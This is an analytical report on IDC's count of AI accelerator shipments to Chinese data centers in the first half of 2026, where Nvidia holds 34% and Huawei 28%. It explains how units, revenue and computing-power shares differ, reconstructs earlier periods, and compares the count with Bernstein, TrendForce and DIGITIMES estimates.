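# Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026

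## AI accelerators and how their sales in China are counted

Nvidia accounted for 34% of the AI accelerators shipped to data centers in China between January and June 2026, and Huawei for 28%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Reuters reported in October 2026, as cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Both percentages are shares of units shipped, so their meaning depends on what IDC counts as a unit, how it arrives at the number, and how much work one company's unit can do compared with another's.

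### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a processor built or used to train and run AI models. This work consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in very large tables. An accelerator performs far more of these operations at once than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer.

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training takes weeks, while a user expects an answer within seconds (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). The two jobs also strain different parts of the hardware.

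A language model deals with a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt together. This resembles training: the processor does plenty of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed sets the pace. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the processor must fetch the parameters from memory again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, state the limit as a formula:

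achievable speed = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

Here *P* is the processor's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is memory bandwidth (the bytes per second the memory can deliver), and *I* is the number of operations the job performs on each byte. Prefill has a high *I*, so *P* limits its speed. Decode has a low *I*, so *B* limits its speed and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

The bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list a peak of 1,254 gigabytes per second for one stack of the HBM3E generation, and eight stacks on an Nvidia B100. Eight such stacks could deliver about 10,000 gigabytes per second. Patel and Singh put the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at 140 gigabytes. Calculating from the two papers' figures, an accelerator with that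 memory could read all the parameters about 70 times a second, which would limit a single conversation to about 70 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users together raises the total output, because each reading of the parameters produces tokens for many answers. But the processor must also reread a separate record of each conversation, and for long conversations that record can be about as large as the parameters.

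The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs has grown more slowly than their arithmetic speed. According to Ma and Patterson, bandwidth rose 17-fold from 2012 to 2022, while 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold.

Links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one accelerator. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode speed, put the memory needed to serve one such model at 385 gigabytes or more, possibly spread over many chips. Those chips have to exchange partial results. In decode, the messages are small and frequent, so delay hurts performance more than limited link capacity does. In training, large numbers of accelerators work in step over very fast networks, as *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes. An accelerator with a high arithmetic rating can therefore do less useful work than one with a lower rating but better memory and links.

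### GPUs and other designs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable parallel chip originally developed to draw images. Most AI work so far has run on GPUs, which are Nvidia's main product. Patel and Singh call GPUs the flexible default and the workhorse of training.

IDC classifies AI chips that are not GPUs, including Huawei's Ascend chips, as non-GPU accelerators. The designers of such chips typically give up some flexibility to make neural network operations more efficient. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, includes tensor processing units and neural processing units among these specialized designs.

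Some non-GPU accelerators specialize in inference, or running finished models, as Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), an account of the Reuters story, mentions. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units, handle both training and inference, as Ma and Patterson note. The distinction between GPU and non-GPU chips also does not separate foreign chips from Chinese ones, since several Chinese companies make GPUs, including MetaX, whose results appear in Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026).

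### Dies, chips, cards and servers

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into dies. A packaged chip holds one or more dies, and in an AI accelerator it usually also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A card is a circuit board that carries the packaged chip and connects it to power and the rest of the machine. A server is a complete computer, and an AI server commonly holds eight cards.

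Suppose company X sells 10 servers with eight cards each, and every card carries a chip made of two dies. Company Y sells 30 servers with four cards each, and its chips have one die.

| Unit of count | Company X | Company Y | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Cards | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Dies | 160 | 120 | 57% |

X has a quarter of this market or more than half of it, and nobody has misreported anything.

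News reports of IDC's figures are inconsistent about the unit. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story on the 2025 count, gives numbers of accelerator "cards" within a "server market". The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives Nvidia's 2025 total in cards and Huawei's in chips. The Chinese reports of October 2026 also vary. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) counts in 颗, a measure word for small objects such as chips, while 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) uses 块, which can be used for a chip or a board, and once 卡, "card".

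Each card in IDC's numbers probably carries one packaged chip, so counting cards or chips gives the same total. Comparing a factory's die output with shipments, however, requires knowing how many dies go into each chip.

### Sellers and buyers

Nvidia is an American company that designs GPUs and the networking equipment and software that connect them. AMD, also American, is its main rival in GPUs but sells little in China. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs the Ascend accelerators and is the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips. A domestic chip, such as Ascend, is one that a Chinese company designed, wherever it was made.

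ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, needs accelerators for its apps and AI models. Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business, both buys accelerators and designs them through its T-Head unit. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, said in June 2026 that it would bring in more domestic chips in the second half of the year, for its own needs and for outside customers, according to 东方财富网. The state-owned telecom operators run data centers and rent out computing power. Government bodies also buy accelerators, and Beijing has pressed them to choose domestic ones.

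The US government restricts which chips Nvidia may sell in China and bars its most advanced ones. Chinese companies need approval from the Chinese government to import the Nvidia chips that the US allows, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026).

### How IDC builds a shipment count

International Data Corporation (IDC) is an American company founded in 1964 that sells market data and advice to technology companies, their customers and investors. IDC says in *Become a Client* that it employs more than 1,300 analysts. It provides much of its data through trackers, which are databases updated monthly, quarterly or twice a year. They give subscribers the revenues, units sold and average selling prices of competing vendors (IDC, 2025).

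Shipments are the number of units delivered in a period, whatever their power or price. Vendors seldom publish that number by product and country, so market trackers such as IDC have to estimate it. *We examine how IDC operates in NZ* (Mitchell, 2015) describes the procedure, as explained by Ullrich Loeffler, who then ran IDC in Australia and New Zealand. Analysts gather data from vendors, distributors, resellers and buyers. They check these sources against one another within the country, a parallel process checks them again at regional level, and the country totals add up to regional and global ones. Vendors also pay to subscribe to IDC, and some companies tie executives' bonuses to the market shares it publishes, so vendors have reasons both to cooperate with IDC and to dispute its figures.

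IDC's public *Research methodologies* page lists the kinds of report the company sells but does not explain how analysts estimate shipments. IDC sells the exact definitions separately. Its server taxonomy, which IDC (2024) priced at $7,500, has separate rules for when to count a unit, when to count revenue and which vendor to credit. The data sheet for IDC's *Worldwide Quarterly Enterprise Infrastructure Tracker* (2023) treats the People's Republic of China as its own region and groups Hong Kong with the rest of Asia. If IDC uses the same regions to count accelerators, a chip that a Chinese company installs in Hong Kong or Malaysia is not part of the Chinese market.

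*PC sales estimates* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) quotes an unnamed former IDC researcher who gave a much less flattering account of how the company counted personal computers in the late 1990s. The researcher said that in most quarters the team started with the manufacturers' own guidance and adjusted it. For example, the analysts knew that dealers shipped many Apple computers through Miami to Latin America, so they moved a percentage of them from the American total to various Latin American countries, without detailed data on how many had gone where.

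In 1998 the researcher tested the count at what he called choke points, the parts of the supply chain with few enough companies to allow a definitive figure. In a market of about 100 million, he found 20 million processors with no matching computers in the count. He said his colleagues explained the surplus away because adding it would have distorted the historical trend, and whatever did not fit went into the "others" category. He used to tell customers that they could trust little beyond the figures for the major vendors, by region and type of machine.

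This is one anonymous man's recollection of a different product from almost thirty years ago, and IDC's methods may have changed since. *IDC and GTDC Link for NA Distributor Tracker Launch* (Daily Research News Online, 2021) reports that IDC began that year to combine its North American data with distributors' own sales records. Still, the account suggests that a tracker is likely to count the sales of major vendors, such as Nvidia and Huawei, more reliably than goods that reach a country through third parties, as some Nvidia chips may reach China. Because few factories can make the dies for AI chips and few suppliers make HBM, an outsider can also check a shipment count against their output.

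IDC's count for the first half of 2026 puts Nvidia ahead of Huawei, but Huawei disputes this. According to 东方财富网, its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in mid-September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure but that, on the data Huawei could gather, Ascend should already have overtaken it. Xu has an obvious interest in the answer, but ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, also described Chinese companies like Huawei as overtaking Nvidia in their home market.

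Even an exact count of shipments would be a poor measure of use, because a card delivered in June may be running in July or sit in a warehouse for months until a building with enough electricity is ready.

### Share by units, by revenue and by computing power

A company's unit share is its number of units divided by the total for all companies. Revenue share is calculated the same way after multiplying each company's units by their average price, and compute-weighted share after multiplying them by the performance of one unit.

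Companies X and Y again have 80 and 120 cards. X charges $20,000 per card and Y charges $10,000. Each X card does four times as much arithmetic per second as a Y card.

| Measure | Company X | Company Y | X's share | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 80 | 120 | 40% | Y |
| Revenue | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | 57% | X |
| Computing power (Y's card = 1) | 320 | 120 | 73% | X |

Unit share measures each company's portion of the chips delivered to buyers, and it requires the fewest assumptions. Revenue share measures how spending is divided among suppliers, but prices can be hard to establish. A chip that T-Head supplies to Alibaba's own data centers has no open-market price, and a company that sells whole servers also earns revenue from parts other than the accelerator. Shares of revenue and counts of units can't be compared directly. For example, Patel and Singh cite an estimate that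 GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI-accelerator revenue, which can't be checked against a count of units in China.

Compute-weighted share is the closest measure of how much AI a country can train and run, but it is also the most sensitive to its inputs. If X's card has four times the arithmetic speed of Y's but only twice the memory bandwidth, X's share is 73% by arithmetic and 57% by bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is the better guide for a data center that mainly runs decode. Suppose export controls, the US rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them, then limit X to selling a weaker card that only matches Y's. X's compute-weighted share drops to 40% and Y takes the lead, even though both companies ship as many cards as before.

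凤凰网 notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B200 and B300. Without that breakdown, the two unit shares cannot show how far apart Nvidia and Huawei were in computing power.

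## What IDC counted in the first half of 2026

IDC counted about 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped to data centers in China between January and June 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them and Huawei shipped 572,000, or about 84 for every 100 from Nvidia. A year earlier, Huawei shipped about 25 for every 100 from Nvidia, a ratio calculated from the same figures.

### The count by supplier

Most of the figures below come from Reuters, via TechNode and 劉. The unit counts for T-Head and Moore Threads come from an article in the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that 东方财富网 republished. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

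| Supplier | Units shipped | Share | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | up from just over 300,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% | – |
| Cambricon | 90,000–100,000* | 5% | – |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 70,000–90,000* | 4% | – |
| Hygon | 50,000–70,000* | 3% | – |
| Moore Threads | 50,000–100,000 | – | – |
| All others | 265,000–365,000* | 13–18%* | – |
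| Total | 2,008,000 | 100% | up about 5%* |

The ranges reflect rounding. A share given as 4% could be anywhere from 3.5% to 4.5%, or 70,000 to 90,000 units for Kunlunxin, the search firm Baidu's chip company. Rounding alone would allow Cambricon up to 110,000 units, but Southern Metropolis Daily puts Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads at between 50,000 and 100,000 each.

Rounding also exaggerates Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Chinese commentary, such as 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), puts the lead at six percentage points, based on rounded shares of 34% and 28%. Calculated from the units, the shares are 33.8% and 28.5%, a gap of 5.3 points, or 106,000 accelerators.

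IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers, and nine shipped more units than in the first half of 2025. The Chinese companies' combined share is less clear, because the 1.33 million units (66% of the total) shipped by suppliers other than Nvidia presumably include AMD's. AMD shipped roughly 160,000 cards in China in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*, a repost of a news story on IDC's count for that year. If AMD kept that pace, it shipped about 80,000 in the first half of 2026, and the Chinese companies' share was about 62%.

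*AI芯片行业* (2026), an industry overview on the Chinese finance portal 中金在线, puts the domestic share at about 64%. That could be right if AMD's sales nearly halved, but the figure deserves little weight. The article gives no clear source for it, and after quoting IDC figures in which GPUs are just under half of shipments, it states that GPUs make up 89% of China's AI chip market without giving a year or a measure.

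### How the figures became public

IDC did not release the report to the public. Reuters obtained it and published its story on October 13, 2026, and 凤凰网 carried a Chinese account the same day. The Southern Metropolis Daily published its article on October 14, and its reporter also mentions having seen IDC data. The newspaper's numbers for Nvidia and Huawei match those from Reuters, and its 133,000 for T-Head is 6.6% of the total, which fits the 7% in the other accounts. This agreement is good evidence that both newsrooms copied IDC's numbers correctly, but they may have read the same document, so it is not evidence that IDC's count was accurate.

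The mix of products in Nvidia's total is unknown. None of these accounts includes the names of the two Chinese suppliers whose shipments did not grow, AMD's figure for the half-year or a margin of error. It is also unclear from them whether IDC counts Nvidia chips that reached China without US permission. If it doesn't, Nvidia's true share was higher than 34%. Nvidia had not answered a request for comment when 凤凰网 published its report.

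### GPUs and other designs

IDC also divided the market by chip type. According to 劉's account of the Reuters story, non-GPU accelerators rose almost 80% from a year earlier to 1.016 million units, while GPUs fell 26% to 991,000. It was the first time non-GPU accelerators had outnumbered GPUs. The two figures add up to 2.007 million, which matches the total apart from rounding.

There is less evidence for this split than for the two leading suppliers' figures. 虎嗅网 gives the same counts and attributes them to IDC, but does not indicate that its author saw the report. The Southern Metropolis Daily reporter did see IDC data, but the article does not mention the split, so the split depends on Reuters's reading of the report.

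The lead of non-GPU accelerators is also small, at 25,000 units or about 1% of the market, and it depends on how IDC classifies each company's chips. If IDC had classified Kunlunxin's 70,000 to 90,000 units as GPUs instead of non-GPU accelerators, GPUs would have stayed ahead. This uncertainty is much smaller than the change over the year, since non-GPU accelerators made up only about 30% of shipments in the first half of 2025, by calculation.

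IDC says government bodies, internet companies and telecom operators have adopted the non-GPU chips. It also sees competition moving from the speed of a single chip to how well many chips work together in a large cluster. 虎嗅网 describes Huawei as the leading example, saying it sells hundreds of chips with networking and storage as one system and so avoids a card-by-card comparison with Nvidia. Each chip in such a system still counts as one unit, so a few large orders can add thousands of units to a supplier's total.

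### Working back to the first half of 2025

The accounts of IDC's report give few numbers for the first half of 2025, but the growth rates make it possible to recover them. Dividing a 2026 figure by one plus its growth rate gives the figure for a year earlier:

- Nvidia: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 = about 1.21 million
- All GPUs: 991,000 ÷ 0.74 = about 1.34 million
- Non-GPU accelerators: 1,016,000 ÷ 1.8 = about 564,000, or slightly more, because the rise was "almost" 80%

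The market in the first half of 2025 was therefore about 1.9 million units, and Nvidia's share was about 64%. That share could have been anywhere from 62% to 65%, because the growth rates are rounded and the non-GPU increase could be anywhere from 75% to 80%.

All of Nvidia's accelerators here are GPUs, so subtracting its shipments from the GPU total gives other companies' GPU shipments. Subtracting Huawei's shipments from the non-GPU total gives the other non-GPU suppliers' shipments. The changes in the table are calculations, as are all the 2025 figures except Huawei's.

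| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,211,000 | 678,000 | −533,000 |
| GPUs from other makers | 128,000 | 313,000 | +185,000 |
| Huawei | just over 300,000 | 572,000 | about +270,000 |
| Other non-GPU accelerators | about 260,000 | 444,000 | about +180,000 |
| Total | about 1.9 million | 2.008 million | about +100,000 |

Total shipments grew by only about 5%. Suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 637,000 more units than a year earlier, but about five-sixths of that increase only offset the drop in Nvidia's shipments. The additional Chinese chips therefore mostly replaced Nvidia's instead of expanding the market. The total computing power shipped could even have fallen if the Chinese cards were less powerful than the Nvidia cards they replaced.

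The table also shows that shipments of GPUs from makers other than Nvidia grew faster than those of non-GPU chips, rising from roughly 130,000 to 313,000. The 2025 figure is the difference between two much larger estimates, and rounding allows anything from about 110,000 to 150,000, but shipments more than doubled even from the top of that range. This growth complicates two readings of the split between GPUs and non-GPU chips. 中金在线 takes the non-GPU lead as a sign that China's computing hardware is becoming more diverse. 虎嗅网 connects the growth of in-house chips with demand for inference, where a chip built around particular models can be cheaper to run than a GPU, and that demand may well have helped.

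Nvidia therefore accounted for the whole decline in GPUs. Its share of GPU shipments fell from about 90% to 68%, while other GPU makers gained along with Huawei and T-Head. The figures fit better with buyers replacing Nvidia's chips with whatever else they could get than with buyers turning away from GPUs in general, which should have reduced the other GPU makers' sales too.

Much of this shift happened before 2026. IDC counted about 4 million cards in all of 2025, of which Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million, according to Khaleej Times. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves about 2.1 million cards for the second half, of which Nvidia shipped roughly 990,000, or 47%. Nvidia's share therefore fell from 64% in the first half of 2025 to 47% in the second half and 34% in the first half of 2026. Other suppliers' shipments rose from about 0.7 million to 1.1 million and then 1.33 million over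 the same periods, so about two-thirds of their increase came in the second half of 2025. These half-year changes are less exact than the year-on-year comparison because they depend on heavily rounded annual totals and assume that IDC did not revise its 2025 figures before October.

The market shrank by about 4% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell by nearly a third, and the other suppliers' growth of about 20% did not make up for the drop.

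### The 95% that does not fit

One reported figure is inconsistent with the others. According to 劉, IDC credits Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 95% of China's non-GPU accelerators, which would be about 965,000 of the 1.016 million units.

Huawei and T-Head together shipped 705,000 units, so Cambricon and Kunlunxin would have had to ship 260,000 between them. Their shares of 5% and 4% come to only about 180,000. That gives the four companies about 87% of the non-GPU class, or at most 88% if Cambricon and Kunlunxin were both at the top of their rounding ranges. Ignoring the unit counts and taking all four shares at the highest value that rounding permits would give only 91%.

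No account of the report explains the difference. The 95% might be a share of revenue rather than units, but 虎嗅网 and Radar Digital both describe it as a share of shipments. It might also cover a different period, or a longer list of companies with these four given as examples, and a journalist condensing the report could have left out that detail.

An error in the non-GPU total would matter more. If the four companies' roughly 886,000 units were 95% of the class, the class would total about 932,000 units, and GPUs would number about 1.08 million and still lead. The 95% is more likely to be wrong, though, because the reported totals for the two classes add up to the reported market. The safer figure for the four companies' share is about 87%, which leaves about 130,000 non-GPU accelerators to smaller suppliers, rather than about 50,000.

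### What IDC's forecast requires

IDC expects total accelerator shipments in China to grow 19% in full-year 2026 and GPU shipments to fall 9%, 劉 and Radar Digital report. Both forecasts require a much stronger second half.

Growth of 19% from about 4 million units in 2025 would bring the 2026 total to about 4.76 million. Subtracting the first half leaves 2.75 million for July to December, which is 37% more than in the first half of 2026 and 31% more than in the second half of 2025. By the same calculations, the second half of 2025 was only about 10% larger than the first.

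The GPU forecast is harder to check because the 2025 accounts do not include a GPU total. Nvidia's 2.2 million and AMD's 160,000 add up to 2.36 million, which is a minimum because it excludes any GPUs from Chinese makers. The table covers this minimum and an illustrative case in which Chinese companies shipped 200,000 GPUs in 2025. All figures are calculations, in millions of units unless marked as percentages.

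| | Minimum | With 200,000 Chinese GPUs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in 2025 | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| GPUs in 2026, down 9% | 2.15 | 2.33 |
| GPUs needed in the second half of 2026 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Increase on the first half | 17% | 35% |
| Non-GPU accelerators needed in the second half | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Increase on the first half | 57% | 39% |

The forecast fall in GPU shipments for the full year therefore implies a recovery in the second half. Shipments were 26% below the previous year's level in the first half. For the full-year decline to be only 9%, second-half shipments would have to be at least 17% higher than in the first half and about a tenth higher than in the second half of 2025. The more GPUs Chinese companies shipped in 2025, the larger the recovery has to be.

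Nvidia or other makers could supply the increase. In the minimum case, if other makers only repeated their 313,000 GPUs, Nvidia would have to ship about 840,000, a quarter more than in the first half. If Nvidia stayed at 678,000, the others would have to ship about 480,000, roughly 50% more than before, and would continue to replace Nvidia in China. Neither 劉 nor Radar Digital reports which outcome IDC expects.

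## Earlier counts and rival estimates

IDC's figures on AI hardware in China go back several years, but most of the older ones are in dollars. They cover accelerated servers (those with GPUs or other accelerators), and only some of IDC's releases include a chip count.

### IDC's figures since 2022

Li Panpan's *IDC*, written for the trade outlet JW Insights, gives the 2022 figures. Zhitongcaijing's *IDC* (2024) covers 2023, and IDC (2025) published the 2024 figures on its website. The last two rows come from the Reuters stories of April and October 2026. The asterisk marks a calculated figure.

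| Period | Value of accelerated servers | GPU servers' share of value | AI chips shipped | Chinese share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.7 billion | 89% | – | – |
| 2023 | $9.4 billion | 92% | nearly 1.4 million | 14% |
| 2024 | $22.1 billion | 69% | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | about 4 million | 41% |
| First half of 2026 | – | – | 2.008 million | about 62%* |

In 2023, market shares already depended on whether they were measured in units or revenue. GPUs made up 85% of the chips, but GPU servers brought in 92% of server revenue. By these figures, each GPU accounted for about twice as much server revenue as each accelerator of another kind.

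The rows are not a consistent series. IDC reported growth of 104% for 2023, which implies that the 2022 market was worth about $4.6 billion, not $6.7 billion. IDC must have cut its 2022 figure by almost a third or changed what it counted. The 2024 figures have a similar problem. Open Source Linux's *AI Server Boom* gives IDC's figure for the first half of that year as $5 billion, with nearly $0.7 billion of it from non-GPU servers. Subtracting those amounts from the full-year figures leaves about $17 billion for the second half, including roughly $6 billion from non-GPU servers. The nearly ninefold jump in non-GPU server sales looks more like another revision or change of scope, though sales may have grown that fast.

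Tom's Hardware's widely read *China AI Server Market Expected to Quintuple In Size* is almost certainly wrong about the 2023 data. It reports that half a million Chinese chips went into AI servers in the first half of that year and made up 10% of the market. That would mean a market of 5 million chips in six months, but IDC counted under 1.4 million for the whole year. Half a million was probably the total for all chips, of which about 50,000 were Chinese.

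ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* reports two non-IDC estimates of chip numbers for 2024. Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, based its estimate on investment by technology companies, telecom operators and local governments. It estimated 700,000 of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules, and 300,000 Huawei chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated more than 1 million H20s and 550,000 domestic chips, but Caijing said most people in the Chinese industry did not believe those figures. SemiAnalysis's total is more than 50% higher than Caijing's, but Nvidia's share is similar, at about 65% in SemiAnalysis's estimate and 70% in Caijing's.

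Kitty Fok, who heads IDC's China business, put Huawei's share of accelerator chips at 27% in 2024 (IDC, 2025). This does not fit with IDC's later counts, in which Huawei had only about 16% in the first half of 2025, even though its shipments seem to have grown quickly, from 300,000 in 2024 (Caijing) to 812,000 in 2025 (IDC). The 27% probably refers to a narrower market.

### The 2025 count

IDC's full-year 2025 count, which Khaleej Times reported in April 2026, is detailed enough to compare with the first half of 2026. Halving a company's 2025 total gives its average for six months of that year. Asterisks again mark calculations.

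| Supplier | 2025 | Share | Half of 2025* | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 1.1 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 406,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7%* | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | 80,000 | – |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3%* | 58,000 | 70,000–90,000* |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3%* | 58,000 | 90,000–100,000* |
| Hygon | 83,000* | 2%* | 41,000 | 50,000–70,000* |
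| All Chinese makers | 1.65 million | 41% | 825,000 | about 1.25 million* |

T-Head, the second-largest Chinese supplier, only matched its average pace for 2025, while Cambricon shipped at least 50% more than its own average. Cambricon's range stops at 100,000 because Southern Metropolis Daily gave that as the upper limit.

Huawei's figure for the second half of 2025 comes from the same subtraction as Nvidia's. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the Reuters story, puts Huawei's growth between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 at 86%, which implies about 308,000 units in the first half of 2025. All figures in the 2025 columns below are calculated.

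| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
| Huawei | 0.31 million | 0.50 million | 0.57 million |
| Huawei's share | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Nvidia units per Huawei unit | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Huawei made most of its gains in the second half of 2025, when its shipments rose by nearly 200,000. They rose by only about 70,000 in the next six months, and the gap with Nvidia kept narrowing mainly because Nvidia shipped less.

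The figures in the middle column are the least reliable. Rounding alone means Nvidia's could be anywhere from 930,000 to 1.05 million. The two reports also may not count the same products, since the April story describes an "AI accelerator server market" and the October one covers chips for data centers. If the annual report included 200,000 Nvidia cards that the half-yearly report leaves out, Nvidia's second-half figure would be about 790,000, and its decline into 2026 would be 14% instead of 31%. The 44% fall from a year earlier does not have this problem, because the two figures it compares come from the same report.

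### Bernstein, TrendForce and DIGITIMES

News stories often cite IDC's numbers alongside those of three other firms. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) summarizes estimates of shares of China's AI chip market that Bernstein, an investment research firm, made in December 2025. MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse* gives a later version of these estimates. Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* (January 2026) also reports a Bernstein estimate, in which Nvidia and Huawei had equal shares.

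Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports on forecasts that TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, presented at a conference in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* covers another TrendForce forecast, from August. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher that also sells research, issued its own forecast, *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), in April. In July it ran Li's article *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

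| Firm and date | Market | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, December 2025 | AI chips | Nvidia 54% in 2025. In 2026, Huawei 50%, AMD 12%, Nvidia 8% | Estimate for 2025, forecast for 2026 |
| Bernstein, early 2026 | AI chips | Nvidia about 40% in 2025, level with Huawei, and 8% in 2026 | Estimate for 2025, forecast for 2026 |
| DIGITIMES, April 2026 | High-end cloud accelerators from Chinese makers, in units | 2.123 million in 2026, up 136% | Forecast |
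| TrendForce, June 2026 | AI servers | Foreign suppliers 34% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 | Estimate for 2025, forecast for 2026 |
| DIGITIMES, July 2026 | AI chips | Chinese makers above 50% | Level already reached |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | AI accelerators, with a focus on high-end ones | Chinese makers about 90% in 2026 | Forecast |

Two of these forecasts cannot come true on IDC's count. IDC expects about 4.76 million accelerators in 2026. An 8% share for Nvidia would be 381,000, but it had already shipped 678,000 by the end of June. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing more, Chinese data centers would have to take 8.5 million accelerators in 2026 for its share to fall to 8%. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* applies the 90% forecast to 2026, which leaves Nvidia and AMD about 10% between them. That is 476,000 units, also fewer than Nvidia alone had shipped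 by the end of June. Both forecasts could still be right for a market defined differently from IDC's.

The date of Bernstein's 8% forecast is also less certain than it appears in the table. Tom's Hardware cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei as saying the share will fall to 8% "in the coming years", and Chinese media as saying it will do so in 2026.

Forecasts in this market, including IDC's, deserve little weight. In April 2024 IDC expected China's accelerated server market to be worth $12.4 billion in 2028, Zhitongcaijing reported, but the market passed that figure in 2024. Fok posted that Huawei would reach 40% by the end of 2025, but IDC later counted 20% for the year.

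### Why the figures differ

The firms disagree about 2025 as well as 2026, even though 2025 was over when most of them published their estimates. IDC put foreign suppliers' share of the market that year at 59%, while TrendForce put it at 34%.

Some of that gap could come from counting servers instead of cards. A server with Huawei's chips usually holds four to eight of them, according to ChinaTalk. If every foreign card were in an eight-card server and every Chinese card in a four-card server, the foreign share would fall from IDC's 59% of cards to 42% of servers. Even in this extreme case, the share stays above TrendForce's 34%, so TrendForce probably also leaves out products that IDC includes, or measures the market by value.

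DIGITIMES's forecast of 136% growth to 2.123 million implies that Chinese makers shipped about 900,000 high-end accelerators in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators of all kinds. If both are right, DIGITIMES's narrower definition excludes about 750,000 of the Chinese chips in IDC's count, or nearly half. It must also exclude some Nvidia products. Nvidia sells cards for workstations, which are powerful desktop computers, and buyers can install some of these cards in servers. A count that includes them will be higher for Nvidia than a count of only high-end accelerators.

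Bernstein's shares may be based on revenue. Aigazine, a minor website, reports that Bernstein put the market at $37 billion in 2025, with local production at $16 billion, or 43%. That is consistent with the December estimate of 54% for Nvidia, but much less so with the later 40%. Counting revenue instead of units would not easily explain the 40% either. For Nvidia to have 55% of the cards but 40% of the revenue, its average card would have to sell for a little over half the average price of its rivals' cards. This is possible if many of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were cheap, but its chips have usually been more expensive than its rivals'.

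Unofficial imports could matter even more in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at zero in May. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators for the same six months. A firm that counts only official sales of data-center accelerators could therefore put Nvidia's share near zero.

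Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have half of the whole Chinese market, including foreign chips. The DIGITIMES figure of more than 50% appears to be Huawei's share of Chinese makers' shipments only, which IDC put at 49% in 2025. The DIGITIMES claim is much weaker because it could be true even if Nvidia still led the whole market.

The table of 2025 shipments that Tom's Hardware credits to TrendForce is almost certainly IDC's count with the wrong label, so it does not confirm that count. Its figures for the leading suppliers are the same as IDC's, and its 59% share for foreign companies contradicts the 34% that TrendForce presented in June.

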